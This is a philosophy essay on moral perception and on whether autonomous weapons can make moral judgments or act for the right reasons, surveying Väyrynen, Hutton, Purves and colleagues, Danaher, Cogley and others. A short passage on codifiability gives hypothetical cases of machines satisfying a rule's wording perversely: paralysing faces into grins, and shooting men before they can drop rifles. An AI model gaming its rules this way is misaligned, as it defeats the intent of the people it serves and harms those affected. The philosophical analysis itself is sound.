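Toribio reports a related worry from Andrew Cullison. If wrongness were visible, we would expect a passer-by who watched the cat burn and saw nothing wrong to have defective eyesight, but his failure is not one an optician could correct. The usual answer is that he lacks the background needed to see the act as wrong. This is plausible, but it means that much of the explanation lies in his beliefs rather than his eyesight.

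### A quick step in thought

Väyrynen builds his own account around that background. He grants for the sake of argument that people can see a pine tree as a pine tree and that beliefs can affect what they see, but he thinks moral experience needs neither. When Norma turns the corner, she perceives the petrol, the flames and the cat's distress. She already believes that it is normally wrong to make animals suffer for no reason, and training has given her the habit of moving from sights like this to a moral verdict. So her perception and beliefs together trigger a transition in thought, and she represents the act as bad. The same beliefs have helped shape her emotional dispositions, so her revulsion arrives with the verdict and blends with what she sees, and it all seems to her a single experience.

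The transition may be an inference, in a broad sense that includes inferences people don't notice making and whose premises they can't state. Or it may be more like recognising a pattern. Its result need not be a full belief. On this account, Alex also reaches his verdict by a transition in thought, but a slow and conscious one.

Väyrynen uses the example of Marie, a trained physicist, to show that an immediate and reliable reaction need not be perception. When Marie sees a trail of bubbles in a cloud chamber, it strikes her at once that a proton is going by. Her reaction reliably goes with protons, she would not easily have it if no proton were there, and it leads to beliefs more spontaneously than an untrained person's reasoning would. The same three points seemed to show that Norma perceives badness. But they don't establish that Marie has a visual experience of a proton, because trained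 judgment would explain her reaction equally well.

Väyrynen's other example comes from real life. Greg, an experienced wine maker, tastes various qualities in a wine and uses them to classify it as fine or not. Michael, a connoisseur, says he can also taste the fineness itself. Väyrynen sees no reason to think Michael has any training or ability that Greg lacks. They seem to differ only in how immediately they reach a verdict and how closely their satisfaction blends with the taste.

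This account also covers cases in which there is no act to see. A street child's poverty may strike people as bad in a photograph, and a hit-and-run may strike them as bad when they only imagine it or hear about it. One general capacity that takes input from perception, imagination and belief would explain all these cases. Someone who thinks that people perceive badness in events they witness needs a second capacity for the others. Defenders of moral perception can correctly reply that they only claimed that some moral beliefs come from perception, but their theory is still more complicated.

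Optical illusions suggest an objection. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer than the other even when you know they are equal. Similarly, a utilitarian who accepted some justification for burning the cat might be unable to stop the act from striking him as wrong. Väyrynen replies that emotions and habits of thought can be just as persistent. He adds that people check an illusion by looking more closely or measuring the lines. They check whether an act is as wrong as it seems by searching for a relevant fact they have missed or imagining the situation from another point of view, which is more like checking a judgment.

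Väyrynen's argument is good, but it rests on simplicity and so doesn't prove that literal moral perception never happens. Audi's example of a small child is perhaps the hardest for Väyrynen to explain, since the child may have no moral beliefs that could trigger a transition. He could say that the unequal treatment upsets her but that she doesn't yet represent it as unjust.

David Faraci raises a similar issue about moral knowledge, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. A person who sees Vera scowl can tell that she is angry because he knows what a scowl indicates. By the same reasoning, someone who watches the father hug his child can know that the hug is good only if he already knows that parental affection is good. His moral knowledge could not then begin with perception. Werner thinks this demands too much if the observer must be able to state what he knows. Hardly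 anyone can state a theory of what makes something a chair, but people know chairs when they see them. He thinks it is enough to have information, below the level of belief, that reliably takes a person from one perceived property to another. This brings him quite close to Väyrynen, since both now rely on a dependable transition from plain facts to moral ones. They disagree mainly about whether the result belongs to perception or to thought.

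Whichever of them is right, bad background beliefs will tend to produce bad results. Suppose an observer believes that anyone in a hoodie is carrying a knife. When a man in a hoodie pulls out a phone, the belief may cause the observer to see a knife, and the observer may then treat this as further support for the belief.

### Moral words and pyjamas

Some psychologists have claimed that moral content affects what people become aware of. Gantman and Van Bavel (2014), in *The moral pop-out effect*, tested this in three experiments. They showed participants strings of letters very briefly, along with a mask, an image that interferes with seeing the letters. Participants had to decide whether each string formed a word. The researchers matched the moral and non-moral words for length and for how common they were. Participants identified the moral words correctly more often, but only when the display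 time left it unclear what they had seen.

Memory may explain this effect. Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?*, noted that moral words such as "victim" and "punishment" are related in meaning, so reading one makes the next easier to recognise. Unrelated non-moral words lack this advantage, even if researchers match them to the moral words in length and frequency. Firestone and Scholl repeated the procedure with words about clothes, including "pajamas" and "stiletto", and found the same effect. People are unlikely to have a special sensitivity to clothes, so the links in meaning between the words are a more likely cause.

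Defenders of the effect accept that memory plays some part, since nobody could otherwise recognise a word like "kill", but they argue that the importance people attach to morality may still help bring moral words to awareness. This is possible, but the original experiments can't show it if words about clothes produce the same result. In later recordings, brain activity differed between words and non-words about 200 milliseconds after they appeared, and between moral and non-moral words about 100 milliseconds after that. This fits the idea that moral content makes a difference only after some initial perceptual processing.

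Firestone and Scholl make a more general objection in *Cognition does not affect perception*, where they reject the evidence that beliefs, desires and emotions directly influence what people see. If they are right, moral beliefs can't put wrongness into visual experience, and literal moral perception would need some other mechanism, perhaps long training that changes the visual system itself. In any case, the pop-out experiments bear only indirectly on the burning cat. The word "cruel" on a screen isn't cruel, so someone who recognises it quickly has not seen any cruelty. At most, the experiments would show that people notice things with a moral meaning sooner.

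### Attention and emotion

In 2022, Jonna Vance and Werner proposed a kind of moral perception that requires little more than such noticing, and doesn't require wrongness to appear in anyone's experience. They think people's perceptual attention tends to go to "moral difference-makers", the features of a situation that make a moral difference, and that these patterns of attention influence moral judgment. For example, if a car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the colour of the light is a difference-maker, though red has no moral significance of its own.

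Hutton agrees that this would explain how Joan, in Blum's subway example, notices the standing woman's discomfort when John doesn't. It may also explain why discerning people make fewer mistakes about who is suffering. In experiments, people report more accurately what appears on part of a screen when arrows direct their attention there. Attending to some things also means ignoring others, which could help a person pick out part of a busy scene as a situation that calls for moral judgment.

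Vance and Werner cite the pop-out effect as evidence. Toribio argues that cognitive processes explain most of their evidence, and that they need to say more about what drives attention. She argues that attention depends on which information is more accessible to a person. In a prejudiced person, social categories have too much influence on what is accessible, so he may overlook a wrong that would be obvious to someone whose information is organised around moral categories.

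Hutton's main criticism is that attention can't provide moral knowledge. A person could attend to every visible fact about the hoodlums and the cat and still need some way to infer from those facts that the act is wrong. Many relevant facts also aren't visible. To recognise a racist dog whistle, for instance, a listener has to know something about social relations and how people have come to use certain phrases.

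Hutton also thinks that attention can't explain moral conversions, in which an experience causes someone to give up a moral belief. As a young man, Leo Tolstoy believed that executions could be justified if they contributed to social progress. Then he watched one in Paris and heard the severed head thump into the box. He already knew what a guillotine does, so attention alone should not have changed his mind, but he gave up his belief. Hutton attributes the change to horror. In his view, emotions present their objects as good or bad, and so can justify moral beliefs unless the person has evidence that the emotion is misplaced. Emotions also direct attention. For example, anger at a remark keeps a person's attention on it, and the anger may fade once she notices the speaker's wry smile.

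The Tolstoy example is convincing evidence that attention isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence against Väyrynen's view. Tolstoy presumably also believed that it is normally wrong to kill a helpless person. Seeing the execution could have triggered that belief so forcefully that he gave up his theory of progress. Hutton's own account has to allow for misplaced emotions, since he accepts that some people learn to feel negative moral emotions about harmless sexual preferences. He answers that even somewhat unreliable emotions can lead to mostly true beliefs in someone who is alert to signs that an emotion is misplaced.

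### What each account would ask of a machine

If Väyrynen is right, a machine could have most of the ability without having any feelings. It would need to detect the relevant facts and make a trained transition from them to a moral classification. Engineers already build systems that learn to classify what a camera records, so both parts seem possible in principle. Norma's revulsion may make her faster, but Alex reaches the same verdict without it, and a machine might do so more quickly than Alex. However, Alex has moral beliefs and understands what it means for an act to be bad. A program that labels the wounded fighter "protected" might have learned only which images go with that label. Even if the machine's moral classification were correct, it might not take the surrender as a reason not to shoot.

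Literal moral perception would require much more. Perceptual experience is conscious, so a machine without consciousness could not experience an act as wrong. Audi's view has a similar implication, because he holds that moral perception involves a felt sense of wrongness. A machine without consciousness might still give the same verdicts as a person who perceives wrongness.

Vance and Werner describe patterns of attention in experience, but engineers could try to copy the useful part without the experience, by training a system to give priority to a raised hand or a dropped rifle over louder events in the street. The system would then have the relevant facts but would still need some way of judging them, and Väyrynen's trained transition is an obvious candidate.

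On Hutton's account, a machine without emotions would lack one way of discovering that its instructions were wrong. A soldier ordered to shoot anyone who hasn't raised both hands may feel horror when she aims at the wounded man, and conclude that something is wrong with the orders. A similar conflict could arise in software if its training led it to classify the man as surrendering while its instructions still permitted an attack. Its designers would have to decide in advance whether the classification or the instructions should prevail, and they would face Hutton's problem of telling a fitting response from a misplaced one.

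## What is the argument that a machine cannot make moral judgments in combat?

Suppose engineers train a weapon to give a dropped rifle or a raised hand priority over everything else in the street, and it classifies the wounded man as someone it may not attack. Purves and colleagues would deny that it has made a moral judgment, and they think no later model could make one either. They combine the view of McDowell, Dancy and others that morality isn't codifiable with a claim about computers. The argument runs roughly like this:

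1. Deciding whom to kill in war takes moral judgment.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. A programmed machine can only follow a code.
4. So a programmed machine cannot make the judgment that deciding whom to kill requires.

The conclusion follows as long as "code" means the same thing throughout. To conclude that nobody should use autonomous weapons, the three philosophers also rely on an assumption from just war theory that those who act in a war should be moral agents.

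The philosopher John Danaher, who published a critique of the paper in the year it appeared, points out that the paper is mostly devoted to showing that morality isn't codifiable. It says little about the weaker claim, that a machine would need a code, apparently because its authors think this is obvious.

### Four candidates for what judgment requires

Someone who judges well without codified rules must be relying on something else. Purves and colleagues mention wide reflective equilibrium, the ability to perceive facts as moral considerations, moral imagination and moral experience.

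In 1993 James Griffin called reflective equilibrium the dominant view of method in ethics. A soldier might start from the principle that she may shoot any enemy who hasn't signalled surrender, then come across a man too badly burned to signal anything. It seems clear to her that shooting him would be murder, so she changes the principle. In another case she might keep the principle and decide that her intuition was only squeamishness. The equilibrium is "wide" if she also brings in background beliefs, such as those about what makes killing in war permissible at all.

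She perceives the burned man's helplessness as a moral consideration only if she takes it as a reason not to fire. Moral imagination is, roughly, the ability to picture what an act would mean for the people it affects, or to think of an option nobody has offered. Moral experience includes felt states such as guilt or horror, so it requires phenomenal consciousness.

The authors don't choose between the four abilities, because they think a computer could have none of them. This lets them appeal to readers who disagree about what judgment is. Someone who thinks feelings are irrelevant to it may still doubt that a machine could revise its own principles. But because the authors don't say which ability judgment requires, their argument needs all four to be impossible for a computer, and the four don't look equally difficult. Software that revises general rules in the light of cases, and reclassifies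 cases in the light of rules, seems possible if it has some judgments to start from. Moral experience is much harder to imagine in a machine. On that point the authors note that the people who expect engineers to replicate the human mind, such as Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil, are a small minority, and that many philosophers of mind regard the counterexamples of Ned Block and John Searle as conclusive.

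They base their general claim about computers on the work of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of artificial intelligence. Dreyfus attacked what he called the "epistemic assumption", that a computer could reproduce a complex human behaviour with a system of formalised rules. Purves and colleagues apply his criticism to moral deliberation. A computer works through a list of separate instructions, and Dreyfus thought that no such list could capture the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions. An experienced soldier has some idea of how a man moves when he is reaching for a grenade. If a programmer asked her for the rules she uses to recognise that movement, she would leave out most of what she knows, because she has never put it into words.

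This is a strong argument against software built by having experts write down what they know and programmers turn it into instructions. It is less clear whether the argument also applies to software that acquires its knowledge in some other way.

### A claim about every future machine

Purves and colleagues wanted a non-contingent objection, meaning one that doesn't depend on the limits of current technology. The objection that a weapon might mistake crutches for rifles is contingent, because a better camera could fix the problem. They write that, if they are right, their claims "hold for future iterations of AI into perpetuity", and in every possible world that contains minds and morality.

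They combine this with the modest assumption that the weapons have "weak AI", meaning that they make sophisticated decisions, but only in a narrow domain. The weapons can't play chess, diagnose an illness or pass for human in conversation. This assumption is sensible. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, thinks that armies aren't trying to build weapons with general intelligence, which would be more of a drawback than an advantage. But the argument has to rest on the nature of programs in general, not on the narrowness of these ones. If a weapon judged badly only because it knew about nothing except targets, a machine with wider knowledge might judge well, and the objection would be contingent after all.

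One might complain that the objection is still contingent, since morality might turn out to be codifiable or computers capable of uncodifiable judgment. The authors answer that their claims could be false but, if true, are true in principle. Similarly, an unproven mathematical conjecture may be false, but if it is true, no future discovery will make it false.

Danaher more or less accepts this answer, but objects that both claims rest on deeply uncertain metaphysical assumptions. He finds it plausible that moral judgment isn't codifiable but isn't certain of it, and he doubts that anyone could prove it well enough to persuade everybody to reject the weapons. He adds that claims about what AI can never do in principle tend to be disproven. This is a good reason for less confidence, though a weaker one here than it may look, because nobody can tell whether a machine has made a moral judgment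 by watching it perform, the way they can tell whether it has won a game of chess. Near the end of their paper, Purves and colleagues concede the bare possibility that a machine might emulate human moral judgment, and say that this would raise deeply troubling questions.

### Does every decision to kill take moral judgment?

The soldier who has the wounded man in her sights clearly needs judgment, but it is less clear that everyone who kills in war does. In a note, Purves and colleagues acknowledge that many accepted practices, such as bombing, don't give the enemy the option of surrendering. A pilot who bombs an ammunition depot may be carrying out a decision that other officers made the day before, after weighing the danger to nearby houses.

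*Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (MacIntosh, 2016) uses this kind of division of labour to argue for automation. Legislators make laws, judges interpret them and the police make arrests, and a private's responsibilities differ from a corporal's. Nobody has to master the whole of morality, so a robot doesn't have to either. It need not pass what MacIntosh calls a "God level moral Turing test", which would require it to behave as a perfectly wise agent would in every possible situation. It has to do one job as well as the fallible people who do it now, and the system as a whole has to reach a decent standard.

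This works well if nothing of moral importance is likely to change after a commander switches the weapon on. A ship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea may leave very little for anyone to judge. But the man in the street surrendered a second ago, after everyone further up the hierarchy had made their decisions, and only whoever is aiming at him can respond in time. The claim that killing takes moral judgment is therefore too strong if it covers all killing in war, but it holds for a weapon that attacks people who might surrender to it.

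Another worry is that the argument might also condemn driverless cars, which many people welcome. Purves and colleagues were aware of this problem, and Dombrovszki thinks it affects almost every argument against autonomous weapons. City traffic is full of unwritten rules, and a car has to obey a police officer's gestures when the lights are out and perhaps decide whether it may exceed the speed limit by ten per cent. In an emergency, it may also have to choose whom to hit. If such decisions require judgment that can't be codified, and no machine can have that judgment, then no car should make them. One could reply that cars rarely have to choose whom to harm, while weapons do so as part of their normal function. This important difference could justify much stricter rules for weapons, but it doesn't depend on whether moral judgment can be codified, so anyone who relies on it has added a new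 argument.

### How secure is the claim that morality isn't codifiable?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the view that the considerations relevant to moral reasoning are not codifiable "a prominent position", which falls short of a consensus. Purves and colleagues try to show that the view has support well beyond McDowell and Dancy. They quote John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, who wrote that rules of conduct always need exceptions. But Mill attributed this to the complicated nature of human affairs, and he believed in a single ultimate standard, the greatest happiness. His remark therefore counts against complete rules of thumb but hardly against principles.

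Some people who want to build moral machines also provide support for this argument. Drawing on Wittgenstein, *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) argues that more precise wording can't fix a moral rule, because someone can always find a morally repugnant interpretation that fits the words. In an example it takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a machine with the task of making more people happy treats smiles as the best route to happiness, and paralyses everybody's face in a grin because that produces the most smiles for the least effort. Similarly, a weapon with the rule "never shoot a man who has put down his rifle" could comply by shooting men before they can put their rifles down. Even so, the paper's answer to the failure of rules is a different kind of machine, and its subtitle promises a "value-based" approach to building moral agents.

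MacIntosh is more optimistic about rules. He thinks that much of the most important part of our legal and moral lives is the attempt to discipline ourselves to follow rules, which makes us more like robots than we care to admit. He distinguishes two conceptions of law. On the "rote" conception, applying the law means applying unambiguous rules literally and without exception. On the "deliberation" conception, lawyers argue about what ambiguous rules mean and whether they fit the case. Machines could take over much of the law if it is rote, but if it is deliberation, they might be limited to tasks like enforcing parking rules. The laws of war contain some of each. The ban on attacking someone who has surrendered is close to an unambiguous rule, but applying the proportionality rule means arguing about what counts as excessive. MacIntosh adds that knowing what law is includes knowing that one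 should sometimes break it, which is hard to write as a rule.

He thinks the hard part for machines is the perception people share with animals. In 2016 it was easy to write software that calculated income tax, but hard to get a machine to recognise a signature on a cheque. Schieman (2022) quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that "we're least aware of what our minds do best", and warns that the supposedly easy part, building a weapon that obeys the law, might be technically demanding too. He regards whether such a weapon is possible as an empirical question.

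### Two meanings of "code"

Danaher's most important reply is that programmers don't have to write down moral principles for a machine to apply. They can give it a large set of sample cases and a statistical procedure for learning from them, and let it form its own principles.

Zac Cogley makes the same criticism at greater length in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient. He thinks Purves and colleagues relied on an outdated picture of AI. His main example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He says a chess program of the same kind becomes sensitive to things like the king's safety, and this sensitivity guides its moves. Learning changes how the program processes every position, without storing what it has learned as a set of statements, much as a person may recoil from the abuse of a puppy without consulting a principle. Cogley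 also describes Noah Goodall's proposal to train driverless cars on recordings and simulations of crashes and near misses, with people scoring the possible actions as more or less morally correct. He suggests doing the same with battlefield recordings.

Purves and colleagues could answer that a trained network is still a program, and so follows a code. In one sense it does, but when McDowell denied that morality is codifiable, he meant that nobody could state it as principles that a person could apply mechanically. Millions of numbers may determine a network's output without the network containing any such principle.

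*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes a machine that looks up every input in a list and performs the action listed there. If all the actions were good, it would be a perfect moral machine. Any camera can produce only a finite number of images. For a tiny black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 dots, the number is 2^100, or more than a million trillion trillion. If there is a best response to each image, given what the image reveals, then a correct list exists, though nobody could write it out. This doesn't refute McDowell, because the list contains no principles and whoever compiled it would need moral judgment for each entry. But a machine that used the list would be following a code in the computing sense, and it would choose the best response every time.

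The argument depends on what "code" means. If a code is a set of moral principles that someone could state, morality plausibly isn't codifiable, but not every machine is limited to following a code. If a code is any program, machines do follow codes, but McDowell and Dancy gave no reason to think that moral judgment is beyond every program. To show that, Purves and colleagues would need to argue that human brains do something no computer could do.

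Danaher's other suggestion, brain emulation, makes this need more obvious. If engineers could reproduce a human brain in silicon, the copy would presumably respond to a surrendering man much as the original person would, even though nobody had stated a principle for it to follow. The technology was at an early stage when Danaher wrote, and he acknowledged that it may have limits. Purves and colleagues made a claim about all future machines, so they can't dismiss an emulated brain just because it is far from the weak AI they had in mind.

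They do seem to leave some room for learning. In describing weak AI, they allow that a weapon's makers might not understand its decisions, which is truer of a trained network than of most rulebooks. They don't explain how this fits with the claim that the machine only follows a code.

### What has a trained system learned?

A machine that learns from examples and needs no stated principles may still be incapable of moral judgment, depending on what it learned. Suppose people label thousands of recordings according to whether a soldier may attack the person shown, and most of the surrendering men in them are holding white cloth. A network might learn to spare people near white cloth. It would do well on similar recordings but shoot a wounded man who has no white cloth.

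Even a network that reproduced the labels perfectly would be only as good as the people who supplied them. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports criticisms of Delphi, a system that learned from examples to give moral verdicts on situations. Critics objected that an average of people's moral judgments often reflects the majority or the status quo and "is not inherently correct". They also argued that morality is too complex and open-ended for a machine to learn. Cogley, in his essay for The Gradient, accepts that people will disagree about how to score some actions but notes that they largely agree about others, such as killing innocent people in an unprovoked attack. He thinks that a system trained on conflicting examples would accurately reflect human ambivalence. That may be fine for a system that gives advice, but a weapon must still either fire or hold its fire when its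 network gives a half-raised hand an ambivalent score, so its designers have to decide what it does in such cases.

Go and chess are also unusually well suited to machine learning, because their rules define what counts as winning. No rule defines moral success in a street battle. The nearest substitute is the opinion of the people who label the recordings, and they need the same discernment that the machine is supposed to acquire.

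Some philosophers think that learning from cases couldn't produce moral judgment, however good the cases were. Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that practical wisdom (Aristotle's phronesis) is based neither on rules nor on generalisations. If so, a machine can't gain it by forming its own generalisations instead of following ours. But people acquire practical wisdom partly from experience of particular cases, which raises the question of what they get from those cases that a network can't. Groff and Symons define practical wisdom as not being based on rules or generalisations. A critic can accept that definition and ask whether the decision to spare a surrendering man requires practical wisdom in that sense, or only something that reliably leads to the same decision.

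Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, tries to reach a similar conclusion from mathematics. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Passamonti argues that this problem, called the halting problem, makes moral reasoning intractable for machines that infer their own moral principles. But Turing's result only rules out a single method that works for all programs. Engineers can still build a particular program that always stops, for example by giving it a time limit. The soldier also has limited time to think before she must act, and nobody concludes from this that she can't make moral judgments.

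Cogley agrees with Purves and colleagues more than his criticism suggests. He thinks it would be seriously wrong, though not always decisively so, to send a robot among innocent people if it couldn't recognise their innocence and treat it as a strong reason not to attack them. He regards building a robot that can do this as a research challenge. But his examples from games mostly concern recognition that guides choice. A chess program's moves depend on the safety of its king, but whether the program treats danger to the king as a reason, as the soldier treats the man's surrender, is a separate question. Learning from examples removes the need for a stated code but doesn't answer that question.

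### Three kinds of mistake

Even if machines cannot make moral judgments, they might kill fewer of the wrong people. Purves and colleagues take this possibility seriously and distinguish three kinds of mistake. A weapon makes an empirical mistake if it fails to detect a fact that matters, a moral mistake if it detects the facts but misjudges what they require, and a practical mistake if it carries out a sound decision badly, for instance too late.

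An empirical, moral or practical mistake could lead to the same disaster. Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If the aircraft had not detected that all of them were surrendering, its mistake would be empirical. In a version that Cogley describes, it detected the surrender but bombed them because other soldiers had recently used a false surrender to launch an attack. That would be a moral mistake. If the aircraft had called off the attack a second after releasing the bomb, its mistake would be practical.

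The authors grant that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Robots react quickly and don't get tired, bored, hungry or angry. But on this view, they would still make moral mistakes. MacIntosh gives some reason to doubt that. A weapon's programmers can work at leisure, far from the fighting, while colleagues check for bias. They might therefore build in better decisions than a frightened soldier would make, though only for situations they foresee.

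Danaher imagines a soldier who judges soundly but is slow and often misreads the scene, so she selects a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. An autonomous weapon can't use moral reasons at all, but it selects such a target only 5% of the time. Critics of Purves and colleagues think it would be perverse to prefer the soldier merely because her judgment is sound, and Danaher adds that many real soldiers have much worse judgment than this one.

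The figures are invented, and the comparison depends on which mistakes the 5% includes. Suppose testers measured the weapon's error rate in exercises where nobody surrendered. If one in five real encounters involved a surrender, and the weapon got all of those wrong and 5% of the rest, its overall error rate would be 24%, which is worse than the soldier's. Danaher stipulates that the 5% covers all mistakes, including moral ones, and on that assumption his comparison is hard to dispute.

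Purves and colleagues say they aren't arguing for an absolute prohibition on autonomous weapons. They accept that the reason against using the weapons could be outweighed if they were morally much better than human soldiers, for example because they made fewer mistakes. But they think the reason would remain even then, because a machine that chose the right target would not have chosen it for the right reasons.

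## If a weapon picks the right target, does it matter that it acts for no moral reason?

Imagine an autonomous weapon that never makes a mistake. It fires at a fighter while he is shooting from a doorway, and it stops as soon as he drops his rifle and half raises a hand. Purves and colleagues' second objection is that there would still be something wrong with using this weapon. A good soldier would spare the man because he is surrendering, but in their view the weapon doesn't act for that reason or any other. Acting for the right reasons means doing what is right because of the facts that make it right, and they think no weapon can do that.

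Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, notes that this objection stands on its own. It would apply even if someone wrote down a complete moral code and a machine followed it perfectly. In outline, it runs:

1. There is a serious moral reason not to leave decisions to kill to anything that can't make them for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon makes decisions to kill.
3. An autonomous weapon can't act for the right reasons, because it can't act for reasons at all.
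4. So there is a serious moral reason not to let autonomous weapons kill people.

The third premise depends on what it takes to have a reason. Many critics are willing to grant it, and they attack the other two instead.

### Two lawful killers

Most of the support for the first premise comes from two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who joins the army because his country is fighting a just war of self-defence against people he hates. He kills scores of them out of hatred, but he attacks only enemy soldiers and respects proportionality. Purves and colleagues expect readers to agree that it would be wrong to deploy him, and they think his reasons explain why.

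The racist acts for bad reasons, though, whereas the weapon supposedly acts for none. The second soldier, a sociopath whose case Dombrovszki quotes at length, is meant to be a closer match. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he doesn't see the harm an act would do to someone as a reason against it. He enlists, perhaps because he loves following orders, and he too follows the rules on distinction and proportionality. He is good at his job because killing doesn't move him. If it would be wrong to send him to war, the argument goes, it is wrong to send a weapon that is like him in this respect.

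Madock describes the sociopath as killing indiscriminately, but in the original case he doesn't, and the argument works only if he doesn't. If he shot civilians, we could explain what was wrong with deploying him without mentioning his reasons. The mistake is easy to make, and it suggests a problem with the example. Readers may accept that both men obey the rules and still be uneasy about what they would do in other circumstances. A man who longs to kill members of an ethnic group may break the rules when no officer is watching. The sociopath would presumably shoot the wounded fighter if ordered to. So the two cases may only show that people want soldiers who would behave well even if given bad orders.

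Purves and colleagues could reply that this is what comes of acting for the right reasons. That seems true, but it makes right reasons valuable as a safeguard against error, which a weapon that by hypothesis never errs doesn't need. It also matters that the sociopath lacks something we expect of human beings but not of equipment such as parachutes.

The three philosophers acknowledge, with regret, that some sociopaths already serve in armies, but they distinguish between foreseeing that a few will get through recruitment and adopting a national policy of deploying them in large numbers. They also imagine racism as official policy, so that the state endorses the soldier's motives. An army that bought thousands of autonomous weapons would be adopting a policy. But a policy of recruiting racists is appalling partly because it shows the enemy population what the state thinks of them. It is less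 obvious that buying a machine with no opinion of anyone would do the same.

### Moral worth and right intention

Purves and colleagues say their objection fits the philosopher Julia Markovits's account of moral worth, on which an act has moral worth if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant's shopkeeper, who gives honest change only to protect his reputation, does the right thing, but his act has no moral worth. Unlike the shopkeeper, an autonomous weapon could never act for the right reasons, so its act would have no moral worth even if it picked the right target.

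However, moral worth is normally about how much credit someone deserves. A soldier who spares the wounded man in order to earn a week's leave deserves little credit, but sparing him was still right. To condemn a weapon that always does the right thing, Purves and colleagues need the stronger view, which they do defend, that acting rightly requires the right intention, at least where lives are at stake. They also point out that if a weapon performed admirably, there might be nobody to praise, but they think this "merit gap" is a much less serious problem than having nobody to blame for a war crime. That fits badly with their view about intention. If it matters so little that nobody earns credit when a weapon does well, it is hard to see why the lack of moral worth should matter a great deal.

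Purves and colleagues find more support in just war theory, which traditionally requires right intention of those who start a war. A state that has been waiting for an excuse to seize its neighbour's oilfields doesn't meet this requirement, even if the neighbour attacks first. They extend the requirement to individual soldiers, citing Augustine, whose letter to Boniface discusses the proper aims of a man at war, and modern writers such as Thomas Nagel. The doctrine of double effect also gives intention a role in combat. Under this doctrine, a pilot may bomb an arms factory while foreseeing that some people nearby will die, but may not drop the same bombs in order to kill them.

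They borrow an example from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. Motives can therefore change the character of an act, but it doesn't follow that they determine which acts are permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that it would be absurd for a pilot to find out whether he may drop his bombs by examining his own intentions rather than what is on the ground.

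Dombrovszki suggests it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention, since the chain of command makes them responsible for what their soldiers do. Purves and colleagues answer this kind of argument with the example of a police officer, whose intentions seem to matter even when she is only doing her job. They are right that an officer who arrests a burglar out of spite has behaved badly, but few people would want her to release him. The example suggests that her reasons matter more to how we should judge her than to whether she should have made the arrest.

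### The landmine that spares children

Purves and colleagues present all this as a pro tanto objection, meaning it always has some weight but can be outweighed. They call the reason against using autonomous weapons strong, but they don't say how many lives saved would outweigh it.

In a note, the authors consider landmines with better sensors and software, which would explode under soldiers but not under farmers or children. Should an army keep laying ordinary mines because the smart ones would select victims without acting for the right reasons? The authors accept that there would be at least one serious objection to the smart mine that doesn't apply to the ordinary one. But ordinary mines often violate the rule of distinction, and a mine that told soldiers from civilians would be a moral improvement in that respect, so the authors say we would have to weigh that improvement against the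 objection.

It is sensible to allow for weighing, but odd that the ordinary mine has any moral advantage to weigh. It may kill a child who steps on it. The smart mine would not go off, yet the ability that saves her also opens it to a new objection. It is also unclear when a mine begins to choose. Some anti-vehicle mines already need a heavy load to set them off. Suppose a designer adds a sensor that responds to the metal in a tank, then a microphone that recognises its engine, and finally a camera. Each addition reduces the number of people the mine kills by mistake. At some point the mine supposedly acquires a serious moral defect that the previous version lacked, but the objection gives no clear way to tell when.

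A defender of the objection could reply that even a simple mine selects its victims, since it reacts to a sensor and nobody approves the explosion. Both mines would then have the defect of acting for no moral reason, and the smart one would just be better. But the objection would then cover devices as simple as a spring and a pressure plate, and hardly anyone thinks the trouble with those is that they lack good reasons.

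Madock uses a more extreme case against the objection. Two states agree to settle a war by sending only autonomous weapons into a zone with no people in it, and both will accept the result. Nobody suffers or dies, so Madock thinks such a war must be permissible. But the weapons still don't act for the right reasons, so the objection appears to imply that the war is wrong. Madock concludes that Purves and colleagues have identified a regrettable feature of the weapons but missed what matters most in war, which is suffering and death.

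This doesn't refute their claim, because the claim concerns decisions about life and death, and a robot that shoots another robot isn't making one. Even if the objection applied, saving a whole army's lives would surely outweigh it, so a defender of a pro tanto objection could consistently allow this war. The landmine is a harder case for them because it kills people.

In comparing autonomous weapons with driverless cars, Purves and colleagues rely on the fact that cars seldom have to choose whom to harm. Dombrovszki answers that fighters are legitimate targets, so a fair comparison should count only the innocent people each machine kills, and on that count the difference is slight. But the racist soldier kills only legitimate targets, and his case, if it shows anything, shows that a person can have a complaint about how someone came to kill him even when the killing was lawful.

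### Soldiers with bad reasons

Two of the three philosophers, Purves and Jenkins, later admitted a weakness in their objection. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they and the military ethicist Michael Skerker wrote that it "cuts both ways", because a weapon that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would be an argument for replacing them with machines.

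In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, Young (2022) argues that weapons which can't act for the wrong reasons are morally preferable to ordinary troops, even troops who are likely to act for the right reasons, because those troops might still act for the wrong ones. If we consider only reasons for acting, soldiers would be preferable only if they were ideal. He adds that even this preference for ideal soldiers could be challenged by the argument that sending weapons preserves human life.

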